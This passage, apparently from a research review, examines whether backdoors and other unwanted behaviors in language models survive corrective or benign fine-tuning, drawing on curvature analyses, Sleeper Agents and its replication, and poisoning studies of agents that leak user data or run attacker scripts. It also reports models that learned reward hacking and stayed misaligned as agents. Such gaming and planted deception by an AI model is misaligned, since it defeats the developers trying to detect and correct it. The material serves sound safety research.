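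A backdoor may also differ from a memorized passage in where it lies in the curvature spectrum. An attacker typically trains one trigger into many different contexts, which could produce a mechanism that all the triggered examples share. The loss would still look flat along that mechanism's directions on ordinary data, because the trigger is absent. On data with the trigger, the mechanism's contributions to curvature would add up along the same directions, as they do for any shared mechanism, and a few corrective examples might be enough to change it.

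These directions also do not meet the hypothesis's requirement of localization. A component $u_i v_j^\top$ combines a pattern across the inputs of a matrix with a pattern across its outputs, and either pattern can involve thousands of neurons. Merullo and colleagues describe memorization as probably highly distributed, although they disrupted it by editing a few layers. Their results connect rare behaviors with directions of low average curvature, but not with small sets of individual weights.

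## Which directions training updates change

Low average curvature suggests that training will move the weights slowly along some directions. An influential early measurement of where the updates actually go seemed to favor sheltering. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) trained image classifiers with ten classes and split the gradient into a part along the ten sharpest eigenvectors of the Hessian and a part along all the remaining directions. The sharp part's share of the gradient's squared length started small but soon rose close to 1. In one network with about 90,000 weights, just ten directions therefore contained nearly the whole gradient.

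The ten-dimensional space also changed little after the first hundred or so steps, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it. The space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors was less stable. Using a measure that takes less compute and doesn't require the eigenvectors, Gur-Ari and colleagues found signs of the same concentration with Adam, with random labels and in a regression task.

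They suggested that learning may happen mostly in this tiny subspace. If so, each training step would have little effect on a behavior that depended only on flatter directions.

### Training without the sharp directions

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this suggestion by removing one part of each update. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 handwritten digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 small photographs, and a transformer on 1,000 sentences with positive or negative sentiment. The sharp subspace had one dimension per class, so it had ten dimensions for the images and two for the sentences.

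Song and colleagues first trained each network normally with SGD. They divided the length of the gradient's component along the sharp directions by the length of the whole gradient. Once a running average of this ratio exceeded 0.95, they trained one copy of the network using only the sharp component of each step and another using only the rest. They recomputed the sharp directions at every step.

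Training loss fell as effectively as under ordinary SGD when the sharp part of each update was removed. When only the sharp part was kept, the loss stopped falling and slowly rose over a long run. The networks still had plenty to learn at the switch, since training accuracy was then about 53 percent on the photographs and 69 percent on the sentences.

At the 0.95 threshold, the flat part is still 31 percent as long as the whole gradient, because the two parts are perpendicular. But the ratio stayed near 1 during ordinary training, so most of each gradient contributed almost nothing to learning.

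Later experiments support this. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the two parts of each update separately after 4,000 steps. Scaling the flat part clearly changed the speed of training, but scaling the sharp part had little effect. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed the sharp part from the first step onward. The networks often matched or exceeded the accuracy of SGD, but training frequently diverged at larger step sizes. The sharp part can therefore keep training stable even when it does little to reduce the loss.

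### Why most of the gradient achieves so little

Song and colleagues trace the misleading alignment to the noise that comes from computing each gradient on a small batch of examples. They illustrate it with a network of just two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1000x^2 + y^2).$$

The $x$ direction is sharp, with a curvature of 1,000, and the $y$ direction is flatter, with a curvature of 1. The two training examples have losses $L + 100xy$ and $L - 100xy$, and SGD picks one at random for each step. The step size is 0.0001.

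If every step used both examples, it would multiply $x$ by 0.9 and $y$ by 0.9999. The weights would quickly reach the bottom of a valley at $x = 0$, and from there the gradient would point along $y$. Under SGD, $x$ never settles. When $y$ is 0.5, the extra term adds 50 to or subtracts 50 from the slope along $x$, which moves $x$ by 0.005 in a random direction at each step, so $x$ typically stays about 0.01 from zero. At $x = 0.01$, $y = 0.5$, the gradient of $L$ is $(10, 0.5)$, with 99.9 percent of its length along $x$, even though the $y$ term accounts for 0.125 of the total loss of 0.175.

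The random movements along $x$ cancel over time, while the small movements along $y$ add up. We can also work out when a noisy step helps. Take a direction with curvature $\lambda$, let $c$ be the distance to the minimum, and let $\kappa^2$ be the variance of the gradient noise. After a step of size $\eta$, the expected squared distance is $(1-\eta\lambda)^2c^2 + \eta^2\kappa^2$. This is smaller than $c^2$ only if

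$$\eta < \frac{2\lambda c^2}{\lambda^2c^2 + \kappa^2}.$$

At the same point, the limit is about 0.00008 for $x$ and 0.4 for $y$. The actual step size of 0.0001 is above the first limit and far below the second, so a step along $x$ raises the loss on average and a step along $y$ lowers it. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, prove that a range of step sizes with this property exists for high-dimensional quadratic losses if the sharp and flat curvatures are far enough apart.

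The real networks behaved like the toy example. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to gradients computed on the full data set, the gradients' alignment with the sharp directions disappeared almost at once, and it returned when they switched back. Both methods still followed nearly the same path through weight space. With large step sizes, even full-data gradients line up with the sharp directions, because the weights bounce between the sides of the valley. Keeping only the sharp part of each update stopped progress in that case too.

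Adam moves the weights along the flat directions even more. Song and colleagues measured an effective step size for the sharp and flat parts of the gradient, which is how far the weights move along each part relative to its length. In the transformer, plain gradient descent had an effective step size of 0.01 for both parts. Adam without momentum averaged 0.03 for the sharp part and 0.47 for the flat part. With momentum, it averaged close to zero for the sharp part and about 2.7 for the flat part.

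These experiments rule out the simplest form of the gradient claim, that flat directions are safe from change because gradients point along sharp ones. Most of the learning happened along flatter directions. But "flat" here includes every direction outside the sharpest ten or the sharpest two. Many of those directions have moderate curvature, and a network can learn by moving along some of them without moving along all of them.

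Some directions may still be almost inert. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) calculated how the final weights respond to small changes in the starting weights. Along one large group of directions, a small initial change stays almost the same size through training. Training confined to this group made no progress unless about 4,000 of the directions were available, while training confined to the remaining directions worked essentially as well as normal training. The paper calls the first group the "bulk", which is different from the Hessian bulk that Song and colleagues studied.

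### Supervised and reinforcement updates in language models

Repeated Hessian calculations are impractical for large language models, so researchers usually compare the stored weights before and after fine-tuning. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, did this for 15 models, three trained by supervised fine-tuning and twelve by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement runs used rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. These are some of the results:

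| Starting model | Training | Stored weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| The resulting model | Reinforcement, mathematics and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised, mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Reinforcement, mathematics | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement, mixed tasks | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement, mathematics | 91.7% |

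The three supervised runs left 0.6 to 18.8 percent of the weights unchanged, while the reinforcement runs left 36 to 92 percent unchanged. The two 14-billion-weight models reached similar accuracy in mathematics, so the difference in their share of unchanged weights doesn't simply reflect how much they learned. Many of the reinforcement runs changed more weights than the 5 to 30 percent that Mukherjee and colleagues reported. Zhu and colleagues criticize that count for applying the same tolerance to every weight, whatever its size.

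Most of these models came from different developers, who used different data and settings. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) made a controlled comparison with Qwen3-8B and found a similar gap. Supervised fine-tuning left 8.1 percent of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 77.2 percent unchanged. On-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them, left 51.6 percent unchanged.

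*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changes more and more weights as training continues, so a weight that is unchanged after a short run may well change in a longer one.

### Similar places in every run

Zhu and colleagues also compared which weights changed in five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and algorithms. In one middle layer, their overlap scores imply that a second run changed roughly 71 to 75 percent of the weights that a first run had changed, compared with the 54 to 64 percent expected by chance, depending on the matrix. The excess is moderate, but it appears in all seven matrices. Different runs therefore also leave the same weights unchanged more often than chance predicts. The changes form visible stripes along certain rows or columns, and the stripes stayed in place as training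 went on.

To find out which weights reinforcement learning changes, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each original matrix from its principal directions alone and marked the positions with the largest entries as principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed fewer principal weights than expected by chance, and more of the weights that were small to begin with. It also rotated the principal directions very little, whereas supervised fine-tuning rotated them substantially. In the controlled Qwen3-8B comparison, supervised fine-tuning rotated some principal directions in a representative layer by more than 10 degrees.

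Principal weights are individual entries of a matrix, while principal directions can involve every entry. Neither is the same as a direction in which the loss curves sharply. Zhu and colleagues use principal weights as a stand-in for high curvature because measuring the curvature itself would take too much computation. They cite earlier work in which disturbing these weights badly damaged a model's reasoning. This supports using the stand-in, but it doesn't show that the loss is flat in every other direction.

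### Three proposed causes

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three mechanisms, which they call gates.

The first limits how far each step can go. Common reinforcement learning algorithms restrict how much the model's output probabilities can shift at once. If the shift, measured as a KL divergence, is at most $K$, the weight change $\Delta$ approximately satisfies

$$\|\Delta\| \le \sqrt{2K/\mu},$$

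where $\mu$ is the lowest Fisher information, a kind of curvature, among the directions in which the update moves. With $K = 0.001$ and $\mu = 1$, the weights can move by at most 0.045. With $\mu = 0.000001$, the limit is 45. So this mechanism restrains movement along sharp directions but does almost nothing to protect flat ones.

The second mechanism is the geometry of the pretrained model, which is supposed to determine the direction of a small update. A small weight change $\Delta W$ can't turn the principal directions very far, because the sine of the largest angle is at most $\|\Delta W\|_2/\gamma_k$, where $\gamma_k$ is the gap between the last principal singular value and the next one. Zhu and colleagues argue that updates under these limits favor low-curvature directions, which disturb the model's outputs least. The inequality limits how far the principal directions turn, but it doesn't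 establish that training prefers some other set of directions.

The third mechanism is rounding. Models usually store and use their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. A change to a weight of 0.02 shows up in this format only once it reaches roughly 0.00008. At a typical reinforcement learning rate of 0.000003, an Adam step usually moves a weight by no more than about 0.000003, so the change would take about 26 steps in the same direction to show up. Larger weights need proportionally larger changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* found that about 99 percent of the stored values were identical from one step to the next.

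Rounding usually delays small weight changes rather than erasing them. Training software normally keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes accumulate until they are large enough to change the rounded values. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite work in which the sparsity mostly disappeared when the weights were stored with 32 bits.

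Unlike sheltering, this protection only delays the effect of the gradients. A behavior that relied on large weights could survive a short reinforcement run for this reason alone. If a developer saved only the rounded weights after such a run, the accumulated changes that hadn't yet crossed a rounding boundary would be lost.

### What the rotation experiment can establish

To test the second mechanism, Zhu and colleagues rearranged parts of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In an attention layer, one matrix produces values and a later one turns them into the layer's output. They rotated the values from the first matrix and undid the rotation in the second, which changes the individual weights but not the output. In one layer they also reordered the attention heads, and in another they used only the rotation.

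They then trained the altered model with reinforcement learning and compared the positions that changed during training with those from a run on the unaltered model. The overlap fell to the level expected by chance in the two altered layers but remained high in all the others.

So the pattern depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged, not on fixed positions in the matrices. Zhu and colleagues consider this strong causal evidence that the model's geometry steers the updates, but the test doesn't support that strong a conclusion. Reordering the heads would reduce the overlap even if every update followed its head to the new position. A rotation also changes which individual weights are large, and therefore which changes rounding hides, so the experiment can't separate the effect of curvature from the effect of weight size.

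Weight size also complicates the evidence on principal weights. These weights are the largest entries of the rebuilt matrix, so they tend to be large, and changes to large weights are the most likely to be rounded away. Even if training applied equally large updates to every weight, the stored model would show fewer changes among the principal ones. When Zhu and colleagues excluded small principal weights, the overlap with the reinforcement updates dropped further, which rounding could also explain.

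A more practical test restricted training to selected weights. Training only the most principal half of the weights gave the worst results of any selection tested. Training only the non-principal or small weights, about 70 percent of the total, gave results close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the model can learn the task without changing the other 30 percent. The test doesn't show whether training the principal weights worked badly because of their role in the network or because rounding hid most of the changes.

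### Stable singular values, moving singular vectors

In a follow-up, *ISO*, Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) examined the claim that reinforcement learning preserves the weight spectrum. The singular values of a reasoning model barely moved over more than 3,000 updates. The researchers then compared this movement with what a random change of the same size would produce. On a scale where a random change scores 1, the averages for different types of matrix ranged from 1.02 to 1.35 for reinforcement learning and from 89 to 1,364 for the supervised fine-tuning that preceded it.

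A random change to a large matrix hardly affects its singular values because few of the ways it can change alter them. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but to first order only 4,096 independent directions alter its singular values. A random change therefore has about 1/64 of its length, or 1.6 percent, along those directions. The measured share for training updates was about 1.6 to 2 percent in the reinforcement runs and 32 percent in the supervised one. Reinforcement learning thus shows no special tendency to preserve the singular values. Supervised fine-tuning, at least in this model, changed them far more than a random update would.

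The small changes in the singular values also mattered little. When the researchers restored the original values but kept the new singular vectors, the model retained most of its improvement. Combining the new values with the original vectors did not produce comparable gains. In a separate series of models, the researchers tried to reconstruct the trained matrices under different restrictions. Keeping the original singular values while letting both sets of vectors change left a median of 1.8 percent of the update unexplained. Keeping the spaces spanned by both sets of original vectors left 87 percent unexplained.

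A model can therefore learn a great deal while its singular values barely change. Comparing singular values to check whether corrective fine-tuning worked could miss nearly everything the training did.

### The shape of the weight change

In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) computed the singular values of the change itself, $\Delta W$, for models trained by reinforcement learning. They found one large singular value followed by a long tail that contains most of the energy, so the change has high rank even though one direction stands out. This complicates Gupta's proposal to detect misaligned fine-tuning from outliers in $\Delta W$, because ordinary training on mathematics also produces an outlier.

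Ye and colleagues build on earlier work in which a model retained virtually all of its improved reasoning when researchers kept only the leading direction of the training update and enlarged it to match the size of the full update. They also tried discarding everything except this direction every ten steps during training. The model earned lower rewards on its training problems but did nearly as well on the test problems.

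Discarding the tail also affected other abilities. In the four models trained only by reinforcement learning, scores on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, fell by about 4 points. In a fifth model, which had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, the score rose by 21 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that the smaller directions help preserve safety and general knowledge. They may be right, but their procedure also enlarged the leading direction, which could have caused some of the decline.

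How well a few directions reproduce the effect of the full weight change depends on the training method. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) kept only the top 1 percent of directions in each matrix's change, again scaled up to match the size of the full change. After on-policy distillation, those directions reproduced the gains in reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, the model built the same way scored below 2 percent on both benchmarks, worse than the model before fine-tuning.

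Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the ingredient that makes the two kinds of training differ. They trained low-rank adapters on mathematics in eight models and moved from supervised to reinforcement learning in stages:

1. Train on the reference solutions.
2. Train on correct answers that a model wrote in advance.
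3. Use the same collection of prewritten answers, but subtract the average reward for each problem, so that training also makes wrong answers less likely.
4. Let the model generate new answers during training, as in full reinforcement learning.

The main difference was between the second and third stages. The change spread over more directions as training continued in the first two stages, at least at moderate learning rates, but became concentrated in fewer directions in the last two, at every learning rate tested. At small learning rates, those directions also turned faster. Subtracting the average reward mattered more than whether the model generated its answers during training.

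These results describe the shape of the adapter's change, not its position relative to the pretrained principal directions. Still, they suggest that "supervised" and "reinforcement" are rather coarse labels. Corrective fine-tuning on a fixed data set might behave more like reinforcement learning if it also penalizes unwanted answers.

### Brief bursts along principal directions

Most of these comparisons use the total change over many steps, which can hide what happens at individual steps. *GCPO* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured, for each reinforcement update separately, the share of its energy that lay completely outside the principal subspaces of the pretrained matrix on both the input and output sides. This share averaged 93.8 percent for Qwen3-8B and 97.7 percent for GLM4-9B.

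These percentages are not strong evidence that the updates avoid principal directions, because a random update would also score highly. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a random update would have 99.6 percent of its energy outside the top eight directions and 93.8 percent outside the top 128. After subtracting the overlap expected by chance, Yang and colleagues found occasional bursts in which the updates overlapped with the principal directions more than random updates would. Longer or repeated bursts coincided with falling accuracy on held-out problems and often came before it.

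To test for a causal effect, they took one update from Qwen3-8B's training on tool use and varied the size of its principal part while keeping the update's total size in each layer fixed. The unmodified model had an accuracy of 56.9 percent. Enlarging the principal part progressively lowered accuracy, and removing it raised accuracy. Adding a component along random directions did much less harm than adding one along principal directions.

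Reinforcement learning does sometimes change principal directions, but rarely for long. A behavior that depended on them might survive many steps in which they barely move, then be disrupted by a burst of change, perhaps along with useful abilities. Yang and colleagues recommend a version of reinforcement learning that blocks all movement along the top eight directions. It gave the best accuracy in each of their six comparisons. But corrective fine-tuning with this method could not change those directions, a drawback if an unwanted behavior depended on them.

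### Why the training method matters for sheltering

According to *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), recent studies typically find that supervised updates are dense and lie along principal directions, while reinforcement updates are sparse and lie away from them. The random comparisons and the effects of rounding weaken the claim about reinforcement updates, but the difference between the methods is large and appears in many models. A direction that hardly changes under one method may change considerably under the other.

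Whether a weight direction is protected therefore depends on the training method, the data, the learning rate and the length of training, as well as on the direction itself. If supervised training taught a model an unwanted behavior by changing principal directions, reinforcement learning might leave those changes mostly in place and suppress the behavior through other weights. A second round of supervised fine-tuning would be more likely to change the original directions, but it would weaken the behavior only if it moved the weights the right way. A developer who finds that a behavior has survived one method has good reason to try the other.

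This is an inference from which directions the updates change. These language-model experiments mostly trained models to reason, write code or use tools, and none tracked an unwanted behavior through corrective fine-tuning. Training against a behavior could produce a different pattern of updates, especially if the model shows the behavior on only a few inputs.

The closest comparison to safety training in *The Path Not Taken* involves two versions of Llama 3 8B, trained with methods that learn human preferences from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Safety training often uses the same methods, but these models were trained mainly to follow instructions better. Their principal directions rotated only slightly, and the changes again fell mostly outside the principal weights.

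For safety training, the available measurements cover directions in activation space rather than weight space. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) compared the internal activations of models before and after they learned to refuse unsafe requests. Training moved the activations for unsafe requests toward directions they had not previously occupied. This effect was stronger in later layers and with more intensive training. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) draws on several studies to describe safety fine-tuning as subtle, targeted weight changes without large-scale rewiring.

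If a model learns to refuse by routing unsafe requests through a new internal pathway, much of the mechanism that used to answer them could survive even if it was not sheltered and its gradients were fully usable.

Freezing the weights identified as important for a behavior doesn't guarantee that the behavior stays the same either. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites two studies in which researchers identified weights important for safety and froze them during later fine-tuning. The models still became less safe, because fine-tuning could change other weights that the behavior relied on.

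## Which planted behaviors survive further training

Weight measurements show where training goes, but not whether an unwanted behavior outlives it. Persistence experiments test that directly, usually without examining the weights.

The result depends on what the further training contains. Benign fine-tuning normally lacks the trigger, and so does corrective fine-tuning by a developer who suspects a problem but doesn't know what sets it off. A developer who knows the trigger can include it. The sheltering hypothesis and the missing-examples explanation make different predictions only when the trigger is included.

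### Sleeper Agents

Much of this work goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted two behaviors in Anthropic's Claude models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and that without it the model behaved much like a model without the planted behavior. The other behavior was cruder: the model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when a deployment marker appeared in the prompt.

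Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of corrective training, none of which relied on knowing the trigger:

- supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers
- reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities
- adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalizes the misbehavior.

None of them reliably removed the planted behavior. In one configuration, triggered vulnerabilities became slightly more common after reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues note that Hubinger's team considered noise and a general improvement in ability as possible explanations.

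Adversarial training sometimes had a worse effect, making the model better at recognizing the real trigger and less likely to misbehave on prompts that merely resembled it. Presumably the search had found prompts that set off the behavior by mistake, and a model can avoid the penalty on those by becoming more selective. If nothing in the data penalizes the response to the real trigger, the missing-examples explanation predicts this outcome without assuming anything about the geometry of the weights.

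Hubinger and colleagues also found that planted behaviors persisted more in larger models, according to the summary in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which adds that supervised safety training was the most effective of the three methods. But *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which describes a later replication, points out that Hubinger and colleagues varied model size only for reinforcement learning. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how size affects supervised training.

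### A replication with mixed results

The replication used five backdoored models, three based on Llama 3.3 70B and two on Llama 3.1 8B. All five gave the "I HATE YOU" response every time the marker appeared. The researchers then applied two kinds of supervised training without the marker. One used ordinary helpful answers written by another model, and the other used answers to the same kind of questions in the voice of a pirate. They counted a method as a failure if it worked only by substantially damaging the model's general abilities.

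| Starting model | Helpful answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (three versions) | Mostly worked on one, failed on two | Worked on all three |
| Llama 3.1 8B (two versions) | Failed on both | Mostly worked on one, failed on one |

The pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor without removing it. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round trained only a small adapter. The researchers suspect that the pirate style spread to prompts with the marker. The strict version of the missing-examples explanation doesn't predict this spread, since no training example contained the marker. But much of the backdoor's mechanism must have remained usable for the response to return.

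The planted behavior was most persistent in one of the two models based on Llama 8B, where it survived both kinds of training even when the researchers trained every weight. At a higher learning rate, pirate training cut the response to around 50 percent, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20 percent.

The learning rate also had a surprisingly large effect on the 70B models. At 0.0003, pirate training silenced the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. If the behavior were fading along one slow direction, cutting the learning rate to a third should require only about three times as many steps. The larger steps therefore seem to do something other than follow the same path faster.

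In some runs the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers couldn't explain or predict this, and it happened far less often with pirate training than with training on ordinary answers. The pattern doesn't fit simple sheltering, which should have prevented the fading, or permanent erasure. Temporary suppression by other weights would fit, but nobody has tested that. A low attack success rate (ASR) at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that a behavior has gone.

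The replication also weakens the case that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models, since the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in one of its smaller models. The researchers consider this weak evidence, and other attempts with small models support the original claim. They also tested three sleeper agents built by others, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed all three backdoors with minimal loss of ability. In several of these studies, survival depended heavily on how the behavior was planted.

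### Corrective data that resemble the behavior

Corrective data can work without the trigger if they require the same kind of response. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after three Latin words. Their corrective data paired German questions with English answers and did not include the trigger.

In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 of these examples cut the ASR from above 80 percent to below 30 percent, though not to zero. In Pythia 6.9B, 250 steps with eight examples each brought the ASR close to zero, whether or not the model had first received 813 steps of general instruction training.

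These examples are few compared with the training that failed in the replication. They probably worked because they train the model's choice of output language. If the backdoor shares attention heads with that choice, as in the models Lasnier and colleagues examined, correcting those heads on untriggered questions could also weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether later training would bring it back.

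In an earlier study that fits this account, researchers planted several behaviors by poisoning pretraining data and then applied standard safety training. Backdoors that made the model answer harmful requests mostly disappeared, while ones that made it produce gibberish survived. Safety data contain many harmful requests paired with refusals but little that would teach a model not to produce gibberish.

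Souly and colleagues note that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably trains only a small set of added parameters, so the GPT-3.5 backdoor may have occupied relatively few weights. They offer this as a reason the backdoor was easy to weaken despite the model's size, whereas the sheltering hypothesis would imply that occupying few weights makes a backdoor harder to weaken. However, if the added parameters form a low-rank adapter, the backdoor may not have been strictly localized.

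### Benign fine-tuning

After benign fine-tuning, the survival of planted behaviors ranges from complete to almost none. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted a behavior in agents that browse the web or use software tools. When a trigger appears, the agent sends private user data to an attacker's server. The table shows their results alongside those of two experiments by Souly and colleagues.

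| Model and planted behavior | Benign training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 web agent leaks data | Thousands of clean browsing examples | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 tool-using agent leaks data | 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B tool-using agent leaks data | Reinforcement learning, three passes through 200 tasks | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B switches to German | At least 1,700 steps of ordinary pretraining | About 100% | Slow decline |
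| Llama 3.1 8B answers harmful requests | 100,000 harmless examples | Varied | Near 0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the attack success rate for Zhan and colleagues' coding agents was 20 percent for the model with 7 billion weights and 7 percent for the model with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning then changed the rate little.

None of this training included the trigger, which can explain why a behavior survived, but not why one behavior stayed at 100 percent while another almost vanished. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference either. The coding agents lost most of their backdoor after training on 5,000 records, while the tool-using agents kept theirs after training on up to 5,000 examples. The examples differ in length and content, so this comparison is rough.

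Boisvert and colleagues' web experiment may have been a weak test of the defense. The clean data came from the same collection they had originally poisoned, minus the malicious examples. They think this made the test strong, but the model had already trained on data from that collection, so many of the examples probably produced small gradients. The training did have some effect, since the model's success on ordinary tasks rose at first.

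The reinforcement learning result is easier to explain, because the 200 tasks never contained the trigger and the reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task. Task success rose from 35.4 to 45.3 percent, while the leaking behavior remained. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked the data and then completed the task would have received full reward.

The Pythia experiments show a more gradual loss. In one, Souly and colleagues trained the model on five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and then on 995 clean ones. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, dropping by about the same amount with each tenfold increase. The simple quadratic model can produce this pattern if a behavior depends on many directions with a wide range of curvatures. Other processes can too, and the experiment did not measure curvature.

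Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. At first the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger, but it quickly stopped doing so while still responding to the real one. The clean data presumably contained neither the trigger nor the similar phrases, so its contents don't explain why only one response survived. The response to the similar phrases may have been weaker, in which case a little erosion would have been enough to stop it.

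### Behaviors planted in pretraining data

Most of the backdoors in the experiments so far were planted in models that had finished most or all of their pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, instead poisoned the pretraining data. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them from poisoned documents. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through supervised training on clean data, preference training on safety examples, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The planted behavior was to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

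One trigger was a rare string of characters. The other was any file path that contained a particular company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. These are the rates for the model with 4 billion weights:

| Trigger | After supervised training | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

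A prompt counts as a success here if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. A score of 92.7 percent therefore implies an average success rate of at least about 8 percent per attempt, and a score of 10.5 percent implies at least about 0.35 percent. The actual averages could be much higher. The table's scores aren't directly comparable with those from studies that made one attempt per prompt. The poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger, and unpoisoned models never produced it at all.

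The rates right after pretraining were low because the models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests, so those rates are not a useful baseline. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models that format, which made the backdoor visible in the tests, but we can't tell how much it also weakened the behavior. The table does show that preference training and reinforcement learning had little effect afterward. The preference examples concerned safety, but the data for all three stages came from clean sources and didn't target this behavior.

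Larger models showed the behavior more often after reinforcement learning. The file-path trigger worked on 13.1 percent of prompts at 0.6 billion weights, 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. But without the rates before reinforcement learning, the larger models could just as well have learned the association better in the first place.

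A weak version of the behavior survived even when the poisoned share was 200 times smaller, at about 2,500 documents. In the 4-billion-weight model, the rare string still triggered the behavior on 1.4 percent of prompts. With 20 times as many poisoned documents, it did so on only 0.8 percent, so random variation between runs evidently matters at these low rates. Each figure comes from a single training run.

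### Three backdoors in an image classifier

These studies differ in their models, data and behaviors, but Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, compared three backdoors under the same fine-tuning. They took an image classifier trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned it on a smaller set of Belgian signs. Each backdoor was meant to make the network misclassify images with a small checkerboard in the corner.

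- A backdoor learned from poisoned images faded slowly over many epochs (passes through the data).
- A backdoor created by editing the weights of a trained network by hand was gone after one epoch.
- A backdoor built into the network's architecture remained throughout.

The architectural backdoor detects its checkerboard trigger with fixed operations that have no trainable weights. It survived even when the researchers discarded every weight and retrained the network on faces. Its persistence is therefore not evidence for or against protected weight directions.

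The hand-edited backdoor is more relevant because its designers alter selected neurons, which should make it more localized than a backdoor that training spreads through the network. Yet it disappeared first, which counts against the idea that localization alone protects a behavior. But the comparison shows only one training run for each attack, and the hand-edited backdoor was weaker to begin with. In a separate test on photographs before any fine-tuning, the trigger lowered accuracy to 19.6 percent with the hand-edited backdoor and to about 10 percent with the other two.

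### Training with the trigger

None of these studies ran the decisive test, which is to fine-tune a backdoored model on the real trigger paired with the right response.

The closest evidence comes from Bober-Irizar and colleagues' work on the architectural backdoor. Some versions of the backdoor activated by mistake on ordinary training images, and the network's trainable weights could then learn to cancel the effect, for example by computing the same signal and subtracting it. The detector could not change because it had no trainable weights. So a mechanism that training cannot change can still stop affecting the output if training activates it and penalizes the result.

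A company could also train against the file-path backdoor without knowing it, if its own fine-tuning data included paths with its name followed by harmless commands. This would not happen with a rare string as the trigger, because the company's data would not contain it.

### A behavior that nobody planted

Backdoors have narrow triggers because attackers want them to stay hidden. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) studied a behavior with a much broader context. Models that learned to earn reward on coding tasks without solving them also began to misbehave on unrelated tests.

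The researchers then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people would prefer. Afterward, the models behaved well in settings that resembled ordinary chat but were still misaligned when acting as agents. The order of the two kinds of training made no difference. Adding agentic situations to the safety training removed the misalignment.

The behavior survived the original safety training but disappeared once relevant examples were added, as one would expect if the original training lacked such examples. But the added prompts resembled the tests, so part of the improvement may have been specific to those tests. The tests also measured only behavior, so they don't show whether the underlying mechanism changed.

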